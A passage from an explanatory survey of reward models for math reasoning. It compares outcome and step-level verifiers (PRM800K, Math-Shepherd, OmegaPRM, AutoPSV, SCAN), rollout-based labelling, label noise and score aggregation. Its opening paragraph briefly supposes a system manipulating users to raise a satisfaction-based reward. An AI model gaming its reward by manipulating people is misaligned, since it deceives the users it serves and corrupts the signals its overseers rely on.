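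Uesato and colleagues expected the agreement to be weaker outside mathematics. The agreement depends on wrong steps rarely leading to right answers, but on yes-or-no questions they often do. The problem is more serious when bad behaviour improves the outcome. If success is measured by how satisfied users say they are, a system may raise that measure by manipulating them, and a verifier trained on it would learn to score the manipulation highly.

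### Declining to answer

Uesato and colleagues also used the verifier's score to decide when the system should give no answer. The system abstained whenever its chosen solution scored below a threshold. With the fine-tuned model and the PRM, abstaining on 30% of the problems reduced final-answer error on the rest from 14.1% to 2.7%, and abstaining on half reduced it to 1.5%.

Declining to answer also loses many right answers. Out of 100 problems, the system would have got about 14 wrong if it had answered them all. It declines 30, of which it would have got about 12 wrong and 18 right, and makes about 2 mistakes on the other 70. This works well for a tutor who can pass the hard problems to a person, but poorly where every problem needs an answer.

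The ability did not depend on step labels, since the ORM also cut the fine-tuned model's error about fivefold. The reduction was only about threefold for the model trained on final answers alone. That model's higher trace error may be the reason, because sound steps are a less reliable sign of a right answer when a model often reaches right answers through faulty steps.

Neither verifier helped much on unfamiliar problems. The researchers tested the GSM8K-trained systems on 633 pre-algebra problems from MATH, where the fine-tuned model's error rate was 67.6% with majority voting, 65.4% with the ORM and 67.7% with the PRM.

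### OpenAI's larger repeat

In May 2023, Lightman and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a stronger generator, harder problems and about 80 times as many step labels, and this time step labels clearly outperformed answer labels. Their generator was a version of GPT-4 with extra training on mathematical text, and the problems came from MATH. OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), describes the method as rewarding each correct step. In the paper, however, the researchers trained only the verifiers on step labels, leaving the generator unchanged and using the verifiers to choose among its solutions.

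Annotators labelled each step positive if it was correct and moved the solution forward, neutral if it was correct and easy to check but made no progress, and negative otherwise. The annotators could see the correct final answer but not a worked solution, because the researchers did not want to bias them towards one route. DeepMind's annotators had seen both the final answer and a worked solution.

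One problem asks for the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The first two steps of the generator's solution restate the task and outline a plan to factor both numbers, and the annotator marked both neutral. The solution then gives the factorization of 200,000 as 2<sup>9</sup> · 5<sup>4</sup>, which equals 320,000. The annotator marked this step negative and stopped, so the next dozen lines, most of which count the prime factors of 20! correctly, got no labels.

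Stopping at the first mistake saved work and made the comparison fairer. An accurate label for a whole solution already shows whether it contains a mistake, so the step labels add only the location of the first one.

The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The researchers added 4,500 problems from MATH's test set to the training data for more variety, and tested on the remaining 500. In each of ten rounds, they ranked new solutions with their best PRM so far, sent annotators the highest-scoring ones with wrong answers, and retrained the PRM on the results. These solutions are the most useful to label because the PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each. As a result, only 14% of the labelled solutions end in the right answer, although 73% of the labelled steps are correct.

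For the ORM, the researchers sampled 100 solutions per problem at random and took the labels from the final answers. On the 500 test problems, the verifiers chose among up to 1,860 solutions each. A second test used recent exams that the generator could not have seen in its initial training, with 100 solutions per problem. The percentages of problems solved were:

| Test | Problems | Majority vote | ORM | PRM |
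|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 500 | 69.6 | 72.4 | 78.2 |
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0 | 68.9 | 86.7 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7 | 68.9 | 80.0 |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2 | 77.8 | 86.7 |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8 | 49.1 | 53.2 |

(AP exams are taken by American high-school students for college credit, and the AMC is a mathematics competition.)

The PRM was best on every test, while the ORM did worse than plain voting on the three AP exams. On MATH, the PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM, unlike the PRM, got slightly worse when it had more solutions to choose from, as OpenAI's 2021 verifier had beyond 400 samples. The PRM also led at every level of difficulty, which suggests that step labels do more than help locate errors on hard problems, where nearly every solution fails.

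These results still don't isolate the effect of the labels. The ORM's training set was about ten times larger than the PRM's and contained random solutions, while the PRM's contained mostly convincing wrong solutions. Training the ORM on PRM800K alone would have been no fairer, because that dataset has few solutions with right answers. The researchers tried adding PRM800K solutions to the ORM's random ones, but this did not help.

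### The controlled experiment

To compare labels on identical data, Lightman and colleagues moved to much smaller models, which had taken about 200 times less computing power to pretrain. Human labels for an experiment of this size would have cost too much, so the large PRM stood in for the annotators. The researchers sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a small generator and trained three verifiers on the same solutions:

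- One learned from step labels, which the large PRM supplied up to the first step it judged wrong.
- Another learned from one label per solution, which was "correct" only if the large PRM accepted every step.
- The last learned from an ordinary check of the final answer.

In the test, each verifier chose among 500 solutions to each problem. The verifier trained on step labels did best at every training set size. Of the other two, the one with labels from the large PRM clearly beat the one trained on final answers.

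This separates two benefits of step labels. First, the large PRM can reject a solution like E, which a check of the final answer accepts, and that helps even when the verifier receives only one label for the whole solution. Second, step labels show where the first mistake is, which brings a further gain. Lightman and colleagues consider the comparison without false positives more relevant, because they think bad reasoning reaches the right answer more often in MATH than in other areas. In areas where it happens at least as often as in MATH, the larger gap would be the better guide.

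They used the same set-up to measure how much it helps to choose which solutions to label. A small PRM scored 1,000 solutions per problem, and they trained new verifiers mainly on the wrong-answer solutions that it rated highest. They estimate that one labelled solution chosen this way was worth about 2.6 chosen at random. They also tried retraining the selecting PRM between rounds, as they had when collecting PRM800K, but in these small experiments this was unstable and brought no benefit.

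A large PRM supplied the step labels in the controlled experiment, so the results show how well a small verifier can learn from that PRM, and only indirectly how well it would learn from people. The researchers also graded every chosen solution by its final answer and did not measure trace error, so the paper doesn't test DeepMind's finding that the ORM and PRM were about equally good at avoiding wrong steps.

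### Why the two studies disagree

Lightman and colleagues believe the amount of supervision explains the conflict. In their small-scale experiments, a verifier trained on a few step-labelled solutions did about as well as one trained on many answer-labelled solutions, and it did better when trained on more step-labelled solutions. DeepMind had answer labels for about 683,000 solutions and step labels for 1,560, a ratio of more than 400 to 1. OpenAI's ratio was closer to 10 to 1.

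This is plausible, but it doesn't quite fit what DeepMind did. Lightman and colleagues write that process supervision matched outcome supervision with less data in DeepMind's comparison. But DeepMind's PRM started out as the ORM, so it had learned from all of the ORM's data plus the step labels. DeepMind's result shows that 9,856 step labels add little to a verifier that has already learned from hundreds of thousands of answers.

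The choice of problems may matter as much as the number of labels. GSM8K solutions are short, and an ORM trained on them already agreed with the step labels 85% of the time, so a PRM had little to improve. MATH solutions are longer and fail in more ways. Training a PRM on a large number of human labels for GSM8K would separate the two explanations, but neither team did this. The strength of the generator is a less likely cause, because OpenAI's small models showed the advantage too.

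Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, approached the question mathematically. Suppose a learner knows only the total reward of each solution. It can look for a way of rewarding individual steps so that the step rewards add up to the observed totals, and then train a policy as though it had seen those step rewards all along. They proved that, with high probability, the resulting error in estimating how well a policy performs is at most a constant times

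$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here *H* is the number of steps, *n* is the number of solutions, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions considered and δ is the chance that the bound fails. *C* is the largest factor by which the policy favours any single step compared with the data. This single-step factor is surprising because researchers had thought that learning from totals required data covering whole solutions, and the corresponding factor for whole solutions can be exponentially larger.

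The theorem suggests that answer labels contain more usable information than the credit-assignment argument implies, and Jia and colleagues conclude that any gap in practice probably comes from the training methods. The theorem still allows a large gap, however, because doubling the number of steps requires eight times as many solutions to keep the same bound if the other quantities stay the same. It also covers only the total reward, so when that reward is for a correct final answer, the theorem does not bound trace error.

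Lee and colleagues later also found an advantage for step labels in mathematics. They trained both kinds of verifier on PRM800K, and the PRM was better at choosing among 16 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems. But their comparison has a flaw that OpenAI had avoided. Lightman and colleagues had judged PRM800K unsuitable for training an ORM because so few of its solutions are right. When Lee and colleagues extended the test to 14 subjects, including law and health, the ordinary ORM and PRM did about equally well. A language model produced the step labels for those subjects because expert annotators would have cost too much, and in a separate test the PRM was very sensitive to label errors.

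## Labelling steps by how often they lead to the right answer

People labelled about 800,000 steps for PRM800K, and few research groups could afford to repeat that. In December 2023, researchers from Peking University, DeepSeek and elsewhere published *Math-Shepherd*, which describes a way to label steps without human annotators. A language model continues a solution several times from each step, and the step's label depends on how many of these attempts reach the known answer. The idea comes from Monte Carlo tree search, in which game-playing programs evaluate a move by trying many continuations of the game.

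### From rollouts to labels

To label step *i* of a solution, a program does the following:

1. It cuts the solution off after step *i*.
2. It gives the problem and the steps so far to a language model, the *completer*, which finishes the solution *N* times. Each of these completions is a *rollout*.
3. It compares the final answer of every rollout with the answer key.
4. It turns the results into a label.

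The label can take two forms. A *hard label* is 1 if any rollout reaches the right answer, and a *soft label* is the fraction of rollouts that do. If the rollouts from step *i* end in the answers $a_1,\dots,a_N$ and the right answer is $a^*$, then

$$y_i^{\text{hard}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a_j=a^* \text{ for some } j\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad y_i^{\text{soft}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}(a_j=a^*).$$

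Solution C to the egg problem forgets the four eggs that go into the muffins. Suppose the completer takes over after each of its two steps, before the solution has declared 26 to be its answer. With invented counts, the labels might be:

| Cut after | Rollouts that reach 18 | Soft label | Hard label | Is the step correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 − 3 = 13 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 | Yes |
| 13 × 2 = 26 | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 | No |

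In the one successful rollout from the second step, the completer might recover by subtracting the muffins' $8 from the $26. That one success gives the wrong step a hard label of 1, which is a false positive. The opposite error happens on problems that are too hard for the completer. A sound first step on an olympiad problem gets a 0 under either rule if the completer can't finish the problem from there.

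The verifier learns from these labels with the same cross-entropy loss, BCE, that DIVERSE applied to its steps. If $r_i$ is the verifier's score for step *i* and the solution has *K* steps, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRM}}=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathrm{BCE}(y_i,r_i).$$

For the second step of C, a hard label of 1 trains the verifier to give the mistake a score near 1, while the soft label trains it towards a score of 0.125. Math-Shepherd nevertheless used hard labels for training because they fit the ordinary training software for language models. The verifier only has to predict one of two tokens, meaning "has potential" or "no potential".

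An annotator marks whether the work so far is correct, whereas the soft label estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from that step. An ORM's score estimates the same chance, but the ORM is trained on only one outcome for each partial solution, while Math-Shepherd completes each one *N* times. The resulting verifier is a PRM because it is trained on a label for every step, but what it learns lies somewhere between judging correctness and predicting success.

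Hard labels also depend heavily on the number of rollouts. If the completer succeeds from a given step with probability *p*, the step gets a hard label of 1 with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. Take a wrong step from which the completer recovers 5% of the time, and a correct step on a hard problem from which it succeeds 30% of the time:

| Rollouts | Wrong step gets a 1 | Correct step gets a 0 |
|---|---|---|
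| 4 | 19% | 24% |
| 8 | 34% | 6% |
| 16 | 56% | 0.3% |

With hard labels, more rollouts cause more correct steps to be labelled correct, but also more wrong ones, so extra computing power can make the data worse. Soft labels don't have this problem, since more rollouts only bring the fraction closer to *p*.

### How accurate the labels were

The researchers compared labels from several completers with their 160 hand-labelled steps from GSM8K. Hard labels agreed with the human ones most often, at 86%, when the completer was the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 with four rollouts per step. Adding more rollouts lowered that agreement, which the researchers attributed to false positives, while soft labels kept moving closer to the human ones.

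They also compared rollout labels with DIVERSE's two kinds of matching:

| Method | Model | Agreement with people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching by language inference | DeBERTa | 61.3 |
| Matching by language inference | Llama 2, 13B | 75.6 |
| Matching by numbers | None | 75.0 |
| Four rollouts per step | Llama 2, 13B | 85.0 |

The lead over number matching is 16 of the 160 steps, which is probably too large to be chance. But this test's number-matching rule accepted a step if its number appeared in any step of a reference solution. DIVERSE compared the whole sequence of steps from the start of a solution, so the accuracy of its labels may have been somewhat above or below 75%.

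Larger completers gave better labels, as did completers already trained on the problems. When the researchers removed the problems in the 160-step sample from the completer's training data, its labels became clearly worse. They concluded that a completer should learn the problems beforehand. This makes sense for avoiding false negatives, but a completer that remembers an answer might also reach it from a wrong step.

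For the training set, the researchers sampled 15 solutions per problem from each of two models, removed duplicates and labelled the rest with a smaller completer, LLemma-7B, at eight rollouts per step. This gave about 170,000 solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. The 86% figure was measured with a stronger completer and a better number of rollouts on GSM8K, the easier dataset, so the labels the verifier learned from may well have been less accurate, especially on MATH.

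### Choosing answers with Math-Shepherd

The researchers trained an ORM and a PRM on the same solutions, which makes this a cleaner comparison of labels than DeepMind's or OpenAI's large-scale ones. Three generators each wrote 256 solutions per test problem. The verifiers then chose one, with the PRM ranking each solution by its lowest-scoring step. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Generator | Test | Majority vote | ORM | PRM | Vote weighted by ORM | Vote weighted by PRM |
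|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | GSM8K | 88.0 | 91.8 | 93.2 | 92.0 | 92.4 |
| LLemma-34B | GSM8K | 82.6 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 89.6 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek-67B | GSM8K | 88.2 | 92.6 | 93.3 | 92.4 | 92.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | MATH500 | 39.4 | 40.4 | 44.5 | 42.0 | 45.2 |
| LLemma-34B | MATH500 | 44.2 | 43.7 | 46.0 | 45.4 | 47.3 |
| DeepSeek-67B | MATH500 | 45.4 | 45.3 | 47.0 | 47.0 | 48.1 |

(MATH500 is the set of 500 test problems that Lightman and colleagues had used.)

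With DeepSeek-67B on MATH500, the PRM reaches 47.0%, compared with 45.3% for the ORM and 45.4% for voting, a lead of about eight problems. An ORM-weighted vote also reaches 47.0%, so here the better labels raised accuracy no more than a better way of using the old ones did. The main evidence for the PRM is that it beats the ORM in all twelve comparisons in the table. Its lead is larger on MATH than on GSM8K, where it shrinks to 0.1 points in two of the weighted votes. The twelve comparisons share problems and verifiers, so they are far from independent, but they agree with what DeepMind found on GSM8K and OpenAI found on MATH.

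The PRM also needed less data. When both verifiers trained on 10,000 solutions, it was about 4 points ahead of the ORM. On a Hungarian school-leaving exam with 33 questions and 100 marks, which neither verifier had trained for, the PRM's choices earned 9 more marks than the ORM's. In one question, the ORM gave 0.84 to a solution that added up six terms of a sequence as 90 + 15*d* instead of 108 + 15*d*, and 0.73 to a solution with the right answer. The PRM gave the faulty sum 0.53 and chose the solution with the right answer.

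The verifier's size also mattered. As the number of candidate solutions grew, accuracy rose with a 70-billion-parameter verifier but fell with a 7-billion-parameter one. A small verifier judging a large generator's solutions did worse than plain voting. A large verifier judging a small generator's solutions helped a great deal, though anyone who has a large model might prefer to use it to solve the problems directly.

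Math-Shepherd reports that, on MATH, a verifier trained on its automatic labels chose better answers than one trained on PRM800K, OpenAI's human-labelled dataset. The researchers gave two reasons unrelated to the quality of the labels. Their dataset was four times as large, and PRM800K contains solutions by GPT-4, which look different from those of the open models in the test. They said this mismatch might make PRM800K invalid for their purposes and left a proper comparison of human and automatic labels to later work. The result shows that rollout labels are useful when they come from the right kind of solutions, but not that they are as accurate as human labels.

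The researchers also used the PRM's scores as rewards to train generators, which a later section covers.

### The same idea with soft labels

*Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), by a separate team with the same two leading surnames, presents nearly the same method, developed at about the same time. The team called it MiPS, for model-induced process supervision. The generator also acts as the completer, and the verifier learns soft labels. The team used two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 and sampled 32 rollouts per step for GSM8K and 8 for MATH.

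They also applied the method to MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Each line of code counts as a step, and a rollout succeeds if the finished program passes hidden tests. Rollout labelling requires only an automatic check of the result, so it is much easier to apply to programming than a rule that matches numbers.

The MiPS verifier raised accuracy by 0.67 points on GSM8K, 4.16 on MATH and 0.92 on MBPP compared with a verifier trained on answer labels. Because MiPS labels every step, the researchers generated extra solutions for the answer-trained verifier so that it would not have less training data. On MATH, however, both verifiers did worse than majority voting, probably because the solutions were so long that the team had to use the small PaLM 2 to judge the large one's work. Pairing a small verifier with a larger generator also failed in Math-Shepherd.

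The MiPS verifier was trained on one model's successes and failures, but it transferred to another company's model. On GSM8K solutions by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, voting reached 86.2% accuracy, the answer-trained verifier 88.0% and the MiPS verifier 89.1%.

Wang and colleagues argue that soft labels are too low for correct steps, because the completer sometimes fails from them, and that hard labels are too high for wrong steps, because the completer sometimes recovers. Each kind therefore suits a different way of combining step scores into a score for the whole solution, which the next section covers. When each kind was used with the method that suited it, soft labels scored 1.1 to 2.3 points higher on GSM8K with three 7-billion-parameter models. Math-Shepherd had found no real difference between the two. These differences are small enough that the choice of label probably matters less than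 the strength of the completer, at least on GSM8K.

### Finding the first error with fewer rollouts

Rollouts are cheaper than annotators, but a large dataset needs many of them. Ma, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *From Static to Dynamic*, say that a typical Math-Shepherd solution has six to seven steps. At eight rollouts per step, the dataset's 440,000 solutions would have taken more than 20 million rollouts.

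*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Google DeepMind's OmegaPRM, which saves rollouts by looking only for the first error in a solution. Lightman and colleagues had trained on labels that stopped at the first error, so the later steps need no labels. OmegaPRM finds the error by binary search, halving the range of steps to check each time.

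For a wrong solution with 16 steps, the completer first runs eight rollouts from the end of step 8. If at least one reaches the right answer, the program treats steps 1 to 8 as correct and searches steps 9 to 16 for the error. If none does, it searches steps 1 to 8. It then tests the middle of the remaining half, and after four rounds only one step is left. The search takes 4 × 8 = 32 rollouts, compared with 16 × 8 = 128 for testing every step. In general, for a solution of *M* steps with *k* rollouts per tested step, the number of rollouts falls from *kM* to about $k\log_2 M$, so the reduction grows with the length of the solution.

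For OmegaPRM, Luo and colleagues cut solutions into about 16 pieces of similar length, without matching the cuts to logical steps. They had noticed that many of Math-Shepherd's steps weren't coherent units either, and guessed that a PRM doesn't need coherent steps.

The search is valid only if rollouts always succeed before the first error and always fail after it. Luo and colleagues state that they assume no false positives or false negatives. Solution C breaks this assumption, and such a mistake does more harm in a binary search than when every step is tested separately. Suppose the error is in step 3 and the completer still has a 5% chance of recovering at step 8. There is a 34% chance that at least one of the eight rollouts from step 8 succeeds. The program would then move on to the second half and mark steps 3 to 8 as correct without testing most of them. To reduce such errors, the researchers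 left out problems that were very easy or very hard for the completer.

OmegaPRM also saves computation by keeping its rollouts. Math-Shepherd discards each rollout after checking its answer, whereas OmegaPRM can treat a failed rollout as a new wrong solution and search for its first error. It stores the rollouts in a tree. The root is the problem, each branch is a stretch of reasoning, and each node records how often rollouts from that point succeeded. Solutions with the same opening share its branches, so OmegaPRM never tests the same opening twice.

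The program also has to decide which stored rollout to search next. It prefers wrong answers that start from promising places, for much the same reason that OpenAI sent its annotators convincing wrong solutions. For a rollout *r* from a node *s*, it calculates

$$Q(s,r)=\alpha^{\,1-\mathrm{MC}(s)}\,\beta^{\,\mathrm{len}(r)/L},$$

where MC(*s*) is the fraction of successful rollouts from *s* and len(*r*) is the length of the rollout in tokens. Luo and colleagues set α to 0.5, β to 0.9 and *L* to 500. A 500-token rollout scores 0.76 if it starts from a node with 75% success, and 0.54 if the node has 25%. The program adds a bonus for nodes that it has rarely visited, picks the rollout with the highest total and repeats this up to 100 times per problem.

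With the same computing budget, testing every step produced 200,000 labelled examples and OmegaPRM produced 15 million, 75 times as many. Binary search cuts rollouts per solution only about fourfold, so the rest of the gain must come mainly from the tree. Examples from the same tree share long stretches of text, so the larger set is unlikely to contain 75 times as much information. Luo and colleagues trained on a random tenth of the OmegaPRM examples.

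They then compared verifiers trained on different data by using each to weight a vote over 64 solutions. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Training data for the verifier | Gemini Pro, MATH500 | Gemini Pro, GSM8K | Gemma 2 27B, MATH500 | Gemma 2 27B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain vote) | 67.2 | 92.7 | 54.7 | 90.6 |
| Math-Shepherd's own data | 67.2 | 92.7 | 57.4 | 90.5 |
| Every step tested, with Gemini | 67.2 | 91.8 | 55.2 | 91.4 |
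| PRM800K | 67.6 | 92.9 | 57.2 | 91.7 |
| OmegaPRM | 69.4 | 93.6 | 58.2 | 92.2 |

The paper's main result is that Gemini Pro rose from 51% to 69.4% on MATH500. Nearly all of that gain came from sampling 64 solutions and voting, and the verifier added 2.2 points. OmegaPRM still scores best in every column. The fairest comparison is with the data that Luo and colleagues made with Gemini by testing every step, since the solutions came from the same model. OmegaPRM leads it by 2.2 and 3.0 points on MATH500. This supports the practical claim that the tree makes better use of a fixed budget. It is weaker evidence about the accuracy of individual labels, because the OmegaPRM verifier had far more examples.

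Luo and colleagues found a bigger difference between soft and hard labels than the earlier teams had. On a small set of steps from MATH problems, a verifier trained on soft labels classified 70.1% correctly, compared with 63.3% for one trained on hard labels and 64.2% for one trained to prefer the better of two next steps. The choice may have mattered more here because the completer has more chances both to fail and to recover in MATH solutions than in GSM8K solutions.

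### Reading labels off an outcome verifier

If a soft label estimates the chance of success, an ORM can supply a rough version of it without any rollouts. Lu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *AutoPSV*, trained an ORM to predict after every step whether the solution would reach the right answer, and then looked for sudden drops in its score. If $f_t$ is the score after step *t*, the relative change is

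$$\Delta_t=\frac{f_t-f_{t-1}}{f_{t-1}}.$$

The first step that lowers the score by half or more ($\Delta_t\le-0.5$) counts as the first error. That step and all later steps get a 0.

If the ORM scored solution C at 0.8 after the first step and 0.2 after the second, the relative change would be −0.75 and the second step would get a 0. The invented rollout counts show an even steeper drop, from 0.75 to 0.125. The rollouts thus already indicated that the step 13 × 2 = 26 is a mistake, but the hard label discarded this information because it records only whether the count is above zero.

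Lu and colleagues tested the method on equations whose two sides are not equal, an error that a program can find by itself. At the −0.5 threshold, the method caught 90% of these errors, and 85% of the steps it flagged were real errors. But faulty arithmetic is the easiest kind of mistake to check, and the test does not cover cases like the forgotten muffins, where every equation is true.

To label a solution, the completer in a rollout method processes about 2,800 tokens on GSM8K and 21,600 on MATH. The ORM reads the solution only once, which takes 127 and 273 tokens, or 22 and 79 times fewer. Its labels worked about as well. Lu and colleagues trained verifiers on both kinds of label and used them to choose among five solutions from each of three generators. The AutoPSV verifier was ahead in four of the six comparisons, and the largest difference either way was 1.2 points.

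It is less clear whether the step labels improve on the ORM they came from. Training the ORM further on its own step labels raised GSM8K accuracy by 0.2, 1.1 and 0.2 points with the three generators. A new verifier trained only on the step labels scored 1.3 to 2.7 points lower than the ORM. One would expect these results if the labels mostly repeat information the ORM had already learned.

The better argument for the method is that it can label solutions to problems that have no answer key. Lu and colleagues had a language model write 7,000 new problems without answers. Adding the labelled solutions to the GSM8K data raised accuracy by another 1.6 to 2.1 points. Neither rollouts nor ordinary answer labels would have worked on those problems.

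### Spending rollouts where they matter

Later methods still use rollouts but try to choose better steps to run them from. One option is to start the binary search near where the error is likely to be instead of in the middle. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) chooses the starting point from the problem's difficulty, based on where the first errors fell in 22,000 failed solutions. In its example, this finds the error in two rounds instead of three.

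*SAPO* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a verifier to guess where the first error is. Like AutoPSV, it looks for drops in the verifier's score, but it takes the largest drop as the probable first error instead of using a fixed threshold. It then checks the guess with rollouts from only directly before and directly after the suspected step. If the rollouts from before the step succeed and those from after it fail, the guess stands. Otherwise the program changes the label of one step and moves on. A guess that is several steps off therefore stays mostly wrong, and the method relies on repeated rounds in which the verifier gets better at guessing. In tests with a model of half a billion parameters, labelling took two to three times less computation and time than with Math-Shepherd, and also less than with OmegaPRM.

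The number of rollouts can also vary from step to step. Many labelling programs run the same number from every step, often 16, even when the first few all agree. Ma and colleagues start with six, group them by length and by how confident the model was when writing them, and add more, up to 32, where the success rate is still uncertain. On average, steps with a success rate between 40% and 60% got 20 rollouts, while those below 20% or above 80% got about 7.

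Using fewer rollouts for steps with success rates near zero is a sensible way to estimate soft labels. At a true success rate of 50%, 20 rollouts give a standard error of about 11 points, and at 10%, 7 rollouts give about the same. It would be a poor way to assign hard labels, because the steps with success rates near zero are then the doubtful cases. A verifier trained on 200,000 solutions labelled this way had the best average in best-of-N tests with four generators, ahead of verifiers trained on PRM800K and Math-Shepherd data. But Ma and colleagues list MATH500 as both a source of training problems and a test, so the MATH500 part of the comparison is hard to trust.

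The largest saving comes from not labelling some solutions at all. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) first studied where rollout labels go wrong. They ran four completers on 3,400 solutions in which people had marked the first error, with eight rollouts per step, and measured how often each completer could solve each problem from scratch. Labels that placed the error too early occurred mostly on problems that the completer rarely solved. But with the strongest completer, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics, labels that placed the error too late occurred mostly on problems that it usually solved, because it was good at repairing other models' mistakes. Overall, labels were most accurate on problems that the completer usually got right.

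Ding and colleagues therefore ran rollouts only on wrong solutions to such problems. If a solution to one of these problems reached the right answer, they labelled every step correct. This lets through some bad reasoning, like that in solution E, but avoids about 80 rollouts for every ten-step solution. Using a completer with only 1.5 billion parameters, they produced 101,000 labelled solutions in 174 GPU-hours, with 6% of the usual compute.

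They also adjusted the soft labels for the completer's strength by dividing each step's success rate by the completer's success rate on the whole problem, capped at 1. If the completer solves the egg problem 75% of the time, the first step of C goes from 0.75 to 1 and the second from 0.125 to 0.17. On a hard problem that the completer solves 20% of the time, a sound step with a 20% success rate also goes to 1, so the adjustment corrects many false negatives. The program uses these adjusted labels only for steps close to the first point where every rollout fails, because a late label is most likely there, and uses hard labels everywhere else.

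With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen generator and eight solutions per problem, a verifier trained on labels from a small completer averaged 69.1% over four tests. A verifier trained on PRM800K, which human annotators labelled, averaged 69.3%, and voting averaged 68.7%. These results suggest that a small completer can replace the annotators when the verifier is used to choose answers, but with a generator this strong, neither verifier improved much on voting.

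### How noisy the labels are

The most direct measurement so far is much less favourable than Math-Shepherd's 86%. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared hard labels from seven Qwen2.5 completers with the human labels in PRM800K's test data. The completers' labels matched the human ones on only 61% to 67% of the steps. Judging by the paper's F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, the steps were split fairly evenly between right and wrong, so giving every step the same label would have matched the human labels somewhere between 50% and 60% of the time.

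Several things probably explain the gap between the two studies. PRM800K has harder problems, and OpenAI picked most of its solutions because their mistakes were convincing. Modern completers are also better at correcting mistakes, which helps them solve problems but makes them worse at labelling. The three general-purpose completers, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, agreed with people less often than the four mathematical ones, the smallest of which had 1.5 billion. Math-Shepherd's finding that a larger completer gives better labels does not seem to hold for these models.

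In one of the paper's examples, the problem is to find the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10,101. The solution treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37, and gets 484 instead of 40. A verifier trained on hard rollout labels scored the false step at 89 out of 100. In another example, the same verifier gave only 40 out of 100 to a step that correctly converts 212 from base 3 to 23.

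To remove false positives, Xie and colleagues had a language model read each successful rollout. A rollout that reached the answer by explicitly correcting the step no longer counted as a success for that step. With a 14-billion-parameter model as the judge, agreement with people rose for every completer, to between 67% and 71%, which still left about three labels in ten wrong. A judge can't correct false negatives, because a failed rollout contains no evidence that the earlier step was sound. To address these, the researchers trained the verifier in several rounds and replaced a label with the verifier's own score wherever the two strongly disagreed.

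*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026), which deals with problems that include images, presents a mathematical model of the labelling process. In this model, a hard label of 1 becomes steadily less reliable as the share of successful rollouts behind it falls. The second step of C, with one success in eight, has the least reliable kind of positive label. A researcher can therefore discard the solutions with the weakest support without running a judge or any further rollouts.

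This noise can make results worse than using no verifier at all. Xie and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model write eight solutions to each problem in four tests. The model's single most likely solution was right 72.7% of the time on average, and voting was right 75.8% of the time. A verifier trained on 128,000 solutions with uncorrected hard labels chose the right answer 71.5% of the time, less often than either method. Removing the self-corrected rollouts raised this to 74.7%, and the rounds of relabelling raised it to 75.9%, about the same as voting.

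## Choosing an answer from step scores

A step-level verifier scores each step of a solution, but ranking solutions requires a single score for each one. A system therefore has to combine each solution's step scores before using them to choose an answer. Researchers have combined scores and chosen answers in several ways, and the best choice depends on what the scores mean and how reliable they are.

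### Combining the scores of one solution

If a solution's *n* steps have scores $p_1,\dots,p_n$, the three most common rules are

$$s_{\min}=\min_i p_i,\qquad s_{\text{product}}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_i,\qquad s_{\text{last}}=p_n.$$

Math-Shepherd used the minimum, which makes a solution only as good as its weakest step. The three rules can rank the same solutions differently, as with these invented scores for three solutions to one problem:

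| Solution | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 4 steps at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Long and correct | 16 steps at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| Short and wrong | 0.95, 0.95, 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Using the minimum or the last step score rates the two correct solutions alike. Multiplying the step scores gives the long one about half the score of the short one and ranks it below the wrong solution.

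This penalty for length is reasonable if each score is the probability that a step is correct, given that all the earlier steps are. The product is then the probability that the whole solution is correct, by the chain rule of probability. For example, a solution with sixteen steps, each with a 5% risk of error, has a 44% chance of containing no mistakes. A PRM trained on OpenAI's human labels, which stop at the first mistake, roughly estimates this conditional probability for each step. The penalty is unfair if the verifier tends to score correct steps slightly below 1, or if the generator spreads one calculation over several lines.

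DeepMind's labels need a different rule. Uesato and colleagues trained their PRM to predict whether all the steps so far were correct, so each score already includes the risk of error in earlier steps. Multiplying the scores would count the first step's risk again at every later step. The last score is already an estimate for the whole solution.

A verifier trained on rollouts estimates something else again, the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. All its scores for a solution are then forecasts of the same event, made at different points, and multiplying them has no clear meaning. Suppose one solution takes a difficult route and succeeds, while another takes an easier route and goes wrong:

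| Solution | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | Minimum | Product | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, difficult route | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.11 | 0.9 |
| Wrong, easier route | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.4 |

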